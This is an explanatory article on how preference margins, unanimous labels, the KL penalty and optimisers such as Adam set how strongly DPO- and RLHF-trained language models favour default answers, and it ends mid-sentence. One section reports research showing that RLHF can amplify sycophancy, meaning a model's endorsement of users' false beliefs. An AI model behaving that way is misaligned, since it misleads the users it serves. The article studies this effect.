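# How preference margins, unanimous labels and reward variance set the strength of a language model's trained defaults

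## What is a trained default, and what sets its strength?

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes last and adjusts the model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. After these stages, the model often gives the same answer to a question that has many acceptable ones. A trained default is an answer that the model gives with high probability when the prompt does not ask for another.

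When asked to "Write a metaphor involving time", language models tend to compare time to a river. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) prints answers from the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Both versions use the river after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in the finished model. At least some of this default was therefore in place before preference training, though one printed answer per stage can't show how probable the river was at each. Time also makes models' answers look more alike than most topics do. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim that models' metaphors for time collapse into two clusters. It found that they don't, and that time is one of the least diverse topics in the data. Stock names in fiction are another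 familiar default, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions Elara as the signature of Google's Gemma models.

A model can have defaults on moral questions too. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her first novel is bad. Some thoughtful people would advise honesty and others a kind evasion. If a model advises honesty in 98 of 100 new conversations, honesty is its default, even though it will make the case for tact when a user asks for it.

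The strength of a default is the log-odds of that answer against an alternative. Write $\pi(A\mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with answer $A$. Then

$$\text{strength}=\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}.$$

In log-odds, an even split scores 0, a 60/40 split scores 0.41, and a 99/1 split scores 4.6. Log-odds are less familiar than percentages, but they show large differences that percentages obscure. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the rival answer's share by a factor of ten and raises the log-odds by 2.3, more than five times the increase from 50% to 60%. The better reason to use log-odds is that preference training, in theory, adds a number to them.

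### From labels to a preference margin

Preference data consists of comparisons in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. People differ, so each pair has a preference probability $p$, which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first answer. A single label records one such rater's choice, like one response to a poll.

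To train on these comparisons, developers usually convert them into scores. The standard conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a number, the reward $r$, and assumes that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

$$p=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

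Solving for the gap gives the preference margin:

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer the honest answer about the novel, the margin is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The margin is 1.39 at 80% and zero at 50%, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The predicted choices depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

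The conversion relies on a fairly strong assumption about people, since it puts every answer to a prompt on a single scale. It also discards the reasons for a split, so a 60/40 margin looks the same whether raters hold opposed moral views or barely care and choose almost at random.

### What holds the model back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to human comparisons of answers, then trains a model on that reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with simply making high-reward answers as probable as possible. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward with no other constraint gives that answer every time.

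Standard training therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, sample answers from the model in training, take the log of how much more probable each one is now than it was under the reference model, and average. The KL-regularised objective is the expected reward minus this penalty:

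$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$\beta$ is the regularisation strength, and a larger $\beta$ means the model changes less. Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for the same quantity, and some other papers use $\beta$ for its inverse. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it is meant to preserve variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

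How well it does the second job is something one can work out, because the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer starts from its reference probability and gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting the definition of $\pi^{*}$ into the objective turns it into

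$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so no other $\pi$ can do better.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible answer. For two answers to the same prompt nobody needs to. Divide one probability by the other, $Z(x)$ cancels, and taking logs leaves

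$$\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(B\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

At the optimum, the new log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the preference margin divided by $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove the result in this form in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The log-ratio gap, $h$, is how far training has moved the log-odds from those of the reference model, so at the optimum $h$ equals the margin divided by $\beta$.

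### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% default

In the example of the friend's novel, if the reference model is split evenly between honesty and tact, its log-odds are zero, so the trained model's preference comes entirely from the margin. If sixty per cent of raters prefer honesty, the odds among raters are 1.5 to 1.

With $\beta=1$, the trained model's odds are also 1.5 to 1. It advises honesty 60% of the time and matches its raters exactly.

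With $\beta=0.1$, the margin in log-odds is multiplied by ten, which raises the odds to the tenth power. Odds of 1.5 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the model now advises honesty in about 98% of conversations, even though four in ten raters preferred the other answer.

The same arithmetic for other majorities, always from an even reference model:

| Raters who prefer A | Preference margin | Default at β = 1 | Default at β = 0.5 | Default at β = 0.1 |
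|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The right-hand column is the realistic one, because *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The 80% row is an example from that paper. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a 51% majority yields a 98% default.

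A default can end up far stronger than the raters' overall preference for it, even when the raters are unbiased, the reward accurately reflects their disagreement, and training optimizes the objective correctly.

Whether that is bad depends on what the raters disagreed about. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. When raters disagree by mistake, a small $\beta$ acts like a majority vote and removes the noise, as Slocum and colleagues concede. But they are worried about moral disagreement. In their hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among education, a universal basic income and lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that gives the first answer 99% of the time misrepresents that population.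 (If we treat the survey shares as Bradley–Terry scores, with an even reference and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives more than 99.99%.) The margin doesn't distinguish mistakes from moral disagreement, so $\beta$ affects both in the same way.

### When the reference model is not even

The example starts from an even split for simplicity, but that is not very typical. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often put nearly all the probability on one of the two. They suspect this is due to differences in answer length, because each added word lowers a text's probability. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were much less lopsided.

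So the first term of the formula matters. Suppose the reference model advises honesty only 10% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer it. At $\beta=1$ the trained model still advises honesty in only 14% of conversations. At $\beta=0.1$ it does so in 87%. At $\beta\approx0.18$ the labels and the reference model offset each other, and the trained model advises honesty half the time. In GX-Chen and colleagues' view, the real function of $\beta$ is to determine whether the trained model favors the answer with the higher reward or the one with the higher starting probability.

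When two answers earn equal rewards, the margin is zero and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is one possible explanation for the river metaphor. If raters are indifferent between rivers and other decent metaphors, ideal preference training leaves the model's existing preference for rivers unchanged. But this wouldn't explain a further loss of variety, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning kept answers diverse and preference training then narrowed them. Preference training could leave some defaults unchanged and strengthen others.

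The river also shows that a default is normally a kind of answer, worded in many ways, and the formula above compares single texts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with whole classes, such as all the answers that endorse a user's false belief. Their result, rewritten as odds with $\beta$ as the penalty weight, is

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{class }A)}{\pi^{*}(\text{class }B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{class }A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{class }B)}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid B\big]}.$$

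If every answer within a class earns the same reward, this reduces to the two-answer formula. If rewards vary within a class, the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the influence, and more so as $\beta$ shrinks. Rare but very highly rated sycophantic answers can then make sycophancy more common, even when the average sycophantic answer scores below the average correction. Shapira and colleagues also note that the percentages change little when the reference model is already nearly certain. The shift in log-odds is just as large, but it changes the percentages less because little probability is left to move.

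The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only their ratio enters the solution. The table assumes that the reward gap is exactly $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Xiao and colleagues caution that reward models often overfit their comparisons, in which case $\beta$ may partly correct a badly scaled reward, and the amplification relative to real people would differ from the table's. When rewards do not come from a Bradley–Terry fit, nothing ties the reward gap to $p$. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 with $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

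### Two ways to train toward the same answer

The solution $\pi^{*}$ is a destination, and there are two main routes to it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from a fixed set of labelled pairs and never trains a separate reward model. It runs the two-answer formula backwards. If the margin divided by $\beta$ gives $h$, then $\beta h$ is the margin that the model's own probabilities imply, and one can fit it to the labels directly. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

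$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model comes to favor the preferred answer by a wider margin. When labels disagree, some of them push the relative probability in the opposite direction. The two effects balance at $\sigma(\beta h)=p$, which gives the same $h$ as before, the margin divided by $\beta$. This loss remains standard, and *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) starts from it to tune generators of images and protein structures.

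In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to a prompt during training, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. The KL penalty is subtracted from each score. Early RLHF work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL-regularised objective points toward $\pi^{*}$, and Shapira and colleagues add that PPO approximates $\pi^{*}$ only when training runs close to convergence.

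Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the differences between them come from what each learns from during training. DPO can make a default too strong, because labels that never disagree imply an infinite margin and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Reinforcement learning can leave a default too weak, because its updates depend on differences in reward among the sampled answers, which may be tiny.

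## Why do unanimous labels push DPO toward certainty?

Suppose every rater who compares the two answers about the friend's novel prefers the honest one. The labels for that pair are then deterministic: they always favour the same answer, so the observed preference probability is 1. Each of these labels adds the same term to the DPO loss,

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h)=\ln\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio gap between honesty and tact. The slope of this curve is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Since $\sigma$ is positive everywhere, the slope is negative at every finite $h$, and a wider gap always gives a lower loss. The loss is 0.69 at $\beta h=0$, where training begins, 0.0067 at $\beta h=5$ and 0.000045 at $\beta h=10$. It gets as close to zero as one likes without arriving, so no finite $h$ minimises it.

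A single dissenting rater makes the optimal gap finite, because the opposing labels then balance at $\sigma(\beta h)=p$, where $p$ is the majority's share of the labels. If 99 of 100 raters favor honesty, the optimum is $\beta h=4.6$, and if 999 of 1,000 do, it is 6.9. Each dissenting label adds $-\ln\sigma(-\beta h)$ to the loss. This term keeps the gap from growing indefinitely because it increases roughly in proportion to $h$ once $h$ is large. When the labels are unanimous, no term in the loss penalizes a large gap.

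$\beta$ does not stop unanimous labels from pushing DPO toward certainty, even though its purpose is to hold the model near the reference. The DPO loss has no separate penalty for $\beta$ to weight. $\beta$ only multiplies $h$, so changing it stretches or compresses the loss curve horizontally, and the loss still falls without end as $h$ increases.

In October 2023, Azar and colleagues reached the same conclusion by starting from the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p=1$ requires an infinite reward difference. The difference is still infinite after dividing by $\beta$, so the rejected answer gets probability zero whatever $\beta$ is. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite. A model that starts from an even split and moves to giving the honest answer every time incurs a penalty of only $\beta\ln 2$.

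They also object to how the conversion treats nearly unanimous preferences. A rise from 99% to 99.33% adds about as much to the preference margin as a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41), though few people would think the two equally important.

The argument fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. As $h$ grows without limit, the rejected answer's probability must go to zero, but the preferred answer's need not go to one if the model can give other answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both answers in a pair may lose probability even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. *C2-DPO* (2025) gives a related explanation for DPO's weak regularisation, which is that the same loss can be derived from a problem whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, rather than everything the model might write.

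### How quickly the gap widens

Certainty is a limit, so a real run stops short of it, by an amount that depends on the speed of training. Each step is scaled by the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its gradient derivation that the model equals the reference at the start, so $h=0$ and $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is one half. By the time $\beta h$ reaches 5, $\sigma(-\beta h)$ has fallen to about a seventy-fifth of that starting value.

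The simplest case has one pair, one adjustable number ($h$ itself) and plain gradient descent, which moves a parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. The calculation that follows is an illustration for this case, not a published result. With learning rate $\eta$ and $t$ steps, treated as continuous time,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Writing $m=\beta h$ turns this into $(1+e^{m})\,dm=\eta\beta^2\,dt$. Integrating from $m=0$ gives

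$$m+e^{m}-1=\eta\beta^2 t.$$

Once $m$ passes about 3, the exponential dominates the left side and $\beta h\approx\ln(\eta\beta^2t)$, so the gap grows only logarithmically with training time. Raising $\beta h$ by another 2.3 takes ten times as much total training.

The same logarithmic growth occurs in logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features to yes-or-no labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some choice of weights gets every label right, gradient descent makes the weights grow like $\ln t$ while the loss falls like $1/t$. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the result to DPO by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting point, which turns DPO into exactly such a regression. This limits the result, since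 a network that trains for a long time may leave the region where the approximation holds.

Slow growth sounds reassuring, but it protects the model less than one might think. What slows down is $\beta h$, while the strength of the default depends on $h$. The formula above gives the amount of training (steps multiplied by learning rate) that takes an even split to a given default:

| β | Training for a 99% default | Training for a 99.99% default |
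|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 10³⁸ |
| 1 | 103 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 104 | 243 |
| 0.01 | 930 | 1,890 |

At $\beta=10$ the model never gets there in practice, so "whatever $\beta$ is" is true of the limit and false of any run that someone could afford. At $\beta=0.1$, which is within the usual range, a 99% default needs a $\beta h$ of only 0.46. The gradient there still has 77% of its initial size, so the slowdown has hardly begun. (The bottom row takes longer than the one above because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, and a small $\beta$ makes for small steps.)

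Most developers also use training algorithms other than plain gradient descent. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, which cancels much of the shrinkage that produced the logarithm. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for linear models trained with Adam, the loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. A small logistic loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, so the smallest $m$ in the data must grow at least in proportion to that sum. If the learning rate decays like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the smallest $m$ grows at least like $\sqrt{t}$. Their proof leaves out a tiny constant that practical versions of Adam add for stability. According to earlier work they cite, this constant eventually makes Adam behave like gradient descent again, but they argue that few runs last long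 enough for it to matter.

How close a run comes to certainty therefore depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, $\beta$ and, above all, when the developer stops training. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting they describe, but early stopping is not part of the objective. If $\beta$ no longer determines where the policy ends up, the number of training steps does, and developers seldom choose that number with the strength of a default in mind.

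### Unanimous labels without unanimous people

Unanimous labels are common even though few questions have answers that everyone agrees on. Training uses only the labels in the dataset, and a handful of labels often agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent labels all favour it with probability $0.8^3$, or 0.51, and five do so with probability 0.33.

| People who prefer A | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
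|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

*Probability that every label favours A.*

Azar and colleagues use the same 80% example to argue that overfitting can be a substantial problem in practice, especially for language models, where there are so many possible prompts and answers that any one pair gets few labels.

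When each pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 0 or 1, and the label may favour the less popular answer. Suppose a dataset contains many questions like the one about the novel, each with a single label, and 60% of people prefer honesty on each question. If DPO could fit every question separately, it would push the model toward certain honesty on about six questions in ten and certain tact on the other four. Averaged over the questions, the model would match the raters quite well, but it would be nearly certain on each question and would favour the minority's answer on about four in ten.

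DPO also pushes the probability of answers that appear once or twice and never win toward zero for any $\beta$, because lowering it always reduces the loss. Azar and colleagues consider this much more common in real data than an answer that beats all others, since a small dataset drawn from a vast range of answers will contain many that never had a chance to win. They would rather the model stayed close to the reference on these answers, because the data contain so little information about them.

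### Experiments with three and four answers

Azar and colleagues checked the argument on models much smaller than any language model. Each model took no prompt and chose among three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with one adjustable number per answer. The dataset held one label for each pair, with $a$ preferred to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $a$ to $c$. They trained with Adam for 18,000 steps, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine labels per step, and ran each of several values of $\beta$ with ten random seeds.

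DPO put all the probability on $a$ at every $\beta$. IPO, the proposed alternative, gives the gap a finite target and stayed near the reference model when $\beta$ was large. Results hardly differed between seeds, which is not surprising with three numbers to fit and three fixed labels. Training was very long for such a small problem. The learning rates sum to 180 over all steps, and Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as the gradient keeps its sign, so the parameters could move far enough to approach the limit. The runs confirm the derivation, but they don't show how close a short run on a large network would come to that limit.

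Azar and colleagues mention a second possible dataset and set it aside: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$. Working out what DPO does with it (this calculation is not theirs) makes the condition for divergence more precise. Each pair's label is as unanimous as before. But the three log-ratio gaps around the cycle always add up to zero, because every answer's probability enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

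$$h_{ab}+h_{bc}+h_{ca}=0.$$

Widening one gap must narrow another. The total loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero, so DPO leaves the model at the reference for any $\beta$. Unanimous labels within each pair are therefore not enough to drive every gap to infinity. Some change to the model must also widen all the gaps at once, a condition called separability in the results on logistic regression.

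Their last experiment replaces the fixed labels with preference probabilities among four answers. Each entry is the chance that a rater prefers the row's answer to the column's:

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Answer 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Answer 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Answer 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

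Answer 4 beats each of the others three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO favours answer 4, while DPO favours answer 1 because the single preference probability of 0.99 heavily skews DPO's result toward answer 1.

That claim does not follow from the loss they print, at least if every pair is equally common in the data. Let $s_i$ be $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable answer $i$ is than under the reference model. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each answer gives

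$$\sum_j\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_j p_{ij}.$$

The left side is larger for answers with a larger $s_i$, so DPO must rank the answers by their average win rate, shown in the last column of the table. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the same average, called the normalised Borda count, to predict which answer DPO will favour. Answer 4 comes first by a wide margin. Solving the equations with an even reference and $\beta=0.1$ gives answer 4 a probability of about 99.98% under DPO and 78% under IPO.

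Unequal sampling could explain the published result. If the data contained many comparisons of answers 1 and 2 and few of answers 1 and 4, the 0.99 entry could make answer 1 the most probable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies both DPO and IPO, criticizes earlier analyses for neglecting the effect of sampling. In any case, the matrix contains no 0 or 1, so DPO has a finite optimum here and $\beta$ still restrains the policy. At $\beta=1$, answer 4 gets only about half the probability. The difference between 99.98% and 78% comes from the amplification of ordinary majorities, not from unanimous labels.

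### Why a separate reward model may suffer less

Infinite reward differences should also be a problem for RLHF, because developers fit the reward model with the same logistic loss, and on deterministic labels that loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. Azar and colleagues think standard RLHF is more robust in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Regularisation keeps its reward differences finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

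Underfitting the reward model restores the influence of $\beta$, which has no effect in the DPO limit, but it does not make defaults moderate at the values of $\beta$ that developers usually choose. Suppose the reward model stops at a reward difference of 3, which corresponds to a preference probability of 95%, and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. The optimal model then gives the preferred answer 95% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 57% of the time at $\beta=10$. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the log-odds are 30, so the model is practically certain to give the preferred answer. To get an 80% default at that $\beta$, the reward model would have to stop at a difference of 0.14.

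The explanation also depends on how people train reward models. The mathematics doesn't force a reward model to underfit, and the overfitting that Xiao and colleagues warn of would weaken the protection that underfitting provides. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat that dropping the learnt reward removes an important source of regularisation. However, several of them also worked on the original paper, and they restate the argument without testing it.

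If the explanation is right, one remedy is to put the reward model back. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* keeps most of DPO's procedure but trains the language model to match a target supplied by an explicit reward model. According to the paper, the method still needs a reliable reward model, which must be extracted from noisy preference data.

### When similar prompts share a gap

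Most of the reasoning so far assumes that each pair has its own $h$, which can change independently of the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts. This is the main argument against expecting extreme defaults from single labels.

Suppose ten prompts each ask about a different friend's first novel, and each prompt has one label. Six labels favour honesty and four favour tact. If the network must shift the log-odds by the same amount on all ten prompts, the total loss is the same as for one prompt with ten labels, and the optimum is at $\sigma(\beta h)=0.6$. The conflicting labels act as one soft label, so the model recovers the raters' split even though each prompt had only one rater. The cycle of three answers stayed at the reference for much the same reason, because its gaps could not all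 widen together.

If the network can instead treat the ten prompts differently, perhaps because the friends have different names, it can satisfy all ten labels and the gaps diverge again. The disagreement is therefore about how finely the trained model distinguishes prompts. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* similarly frames the question as how closely the model's implied margins can approximate the best possible prediction of the raters' log-odds.

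A result about ordinary logistic regression suggests that both sides are right, at different times in training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with at least as many parameters as examples. Each example has a single, partly random label, and the model has enough parameters that some setting of them almost surely fits every label, including the noisy ones. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, but if it runs to convergence, the loss on new examples becomes infinite and the probabilities stay wrong however much data there is.

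So shared parameters soften the labels for a while, and then the model learns to fit each label individually. A language model has billions of parameters and usually trains on far fewer pairs, so it is probably in the same position. How long this softening lasts is harder to estimate. Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, and their ideal stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. A developer can approximate that time by watching the loss on held-out pairs.

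A machine translation experiment fits the soft-label account. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that when DPO was trained only on pairs with a clear winner, $\beta h$ varied widely on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of about 12 for clear pairs and 9 for ties. When the training data also included tied pairs, the spread was much smaller and the average for ties was close to zero.

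Softening has a limit, however. Even if similar prompts share a gap perfectly and DPO recovers the 60/40 split in the example, the result is $\beta h=0.41$, which is still a 98% default at $\beta=0.1$. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) similarly reports that DPO skewed two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, toward the majority opinion when the preferences in the data conflicted.

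## Do real language models reach these extremes?

The divergence argument is about the log-ratio gap $h$ on a labelled pair, but users see only the model's replies to new prompts. Even on the labelled pair, the probability of each answer can fall while the gap grows.

Suppose the reference model advises honesty about the novel 45% of the time and tact 45% of the time. In the other 10% it does something else, such as asking what the friend hopes to hear. DPO then trains it on labels that favour honesty. Here are two places where it might end up (the numbers are invented):

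| | Honest | Tactful | Something else | Gap h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| One possible outcome | 90% | 1% | 9% | 4.5 |
| Another possible outcome | 9% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 4.5 |

Both outcomes have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two labelled answers' probabilities. In the bottom row, though, honesty has dropped from 45% to 9%, and the model nearly always does something that no rater has compared with anything. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

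*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that the loss can approach its minimum while nearly all the probability goes to answers outside the dataset. The proof assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that each answer has its own adjustable number. Under these assumptions, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability, however small.

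### The gap does grow

Most preference datasets have unanimous labels by construction. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that these datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the majority's choice. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues in which crowdworkers chose between two replies, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B for five epochs (passes through the data) and Llama 2 7B for one, with three runs of each model. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for Llama and searched values from 0.01 to 10 for the smaller models.

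On most training pairs, the loss fell and $\beta h$ rose steadily throughout training. The exceptions were pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly and the trained model came to rank wrongly. On held-out pairs, the loss in most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs was lowest at the end of the first epoch, then rose. So the gap keeps widening on the training pairs after it has stopped improving predictions about other pairs, which fits the result on early stopping in logistic regression.

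In the machine translation experiment, $\beta h$ had a spread of about 12. At $\beta=0.1$, that would correspond to $h=120$, which changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{52}$.

This gap is far larger than near-certainty requires, but it is between two particular texts. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes add up. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.3 and lowers that of every token in the rejected answer by 0.3. Each preferred token becomes about a third more probable and each rejected token about a quarter less, and $h$ is 120. A very large gap between two long texts is therefore compatible with a fairly modest default for one kind of answer over another.

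### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues tested what happens to the preferred answer itself in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, so a single token was a complete answer. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one labelled pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

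| Model | Label | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
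| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is probably the most harmless, although it looks the most dramatic. The tokens that gained probability are the same word in lower case or with a space in front of it, so the model still agrees with the statement. If a default is a kind of answer, this one has hardly changed. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can do more harm, because it can make the model say "Yes".

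The reason lies in how a model chooses its next token. It computes an internal vector from the text so far and compares it with a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, called the token's unembedding. The better the match, the more probable the token. A label that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ pushes the internal vector along the difference between their two unembeddings, and Razin and colleagues show that each other token gains according to how well it lines up with that difference:

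$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle+\text{a term that is the same for every } z.$$

A made-up example with two dimensions shows what can go wrong. The first dimension runs from denial to agreement and the second from emphatic to plain. "No" is at $(-1,\,0.2)$, "Never" at $(-1.2,\,-0.9)$ and "Yes" at $(1,\,0.3)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0.2,\,1.1)$, which is mainly plainness because their shared denial mostly cancels out. The dot product with this direction is 0.02 for "No", −1.23 for "Never" and 0.53 for "Yes". Moving in this direction therefore widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

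Longer answers behave similarly. Write $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues score the similarity of a pair as

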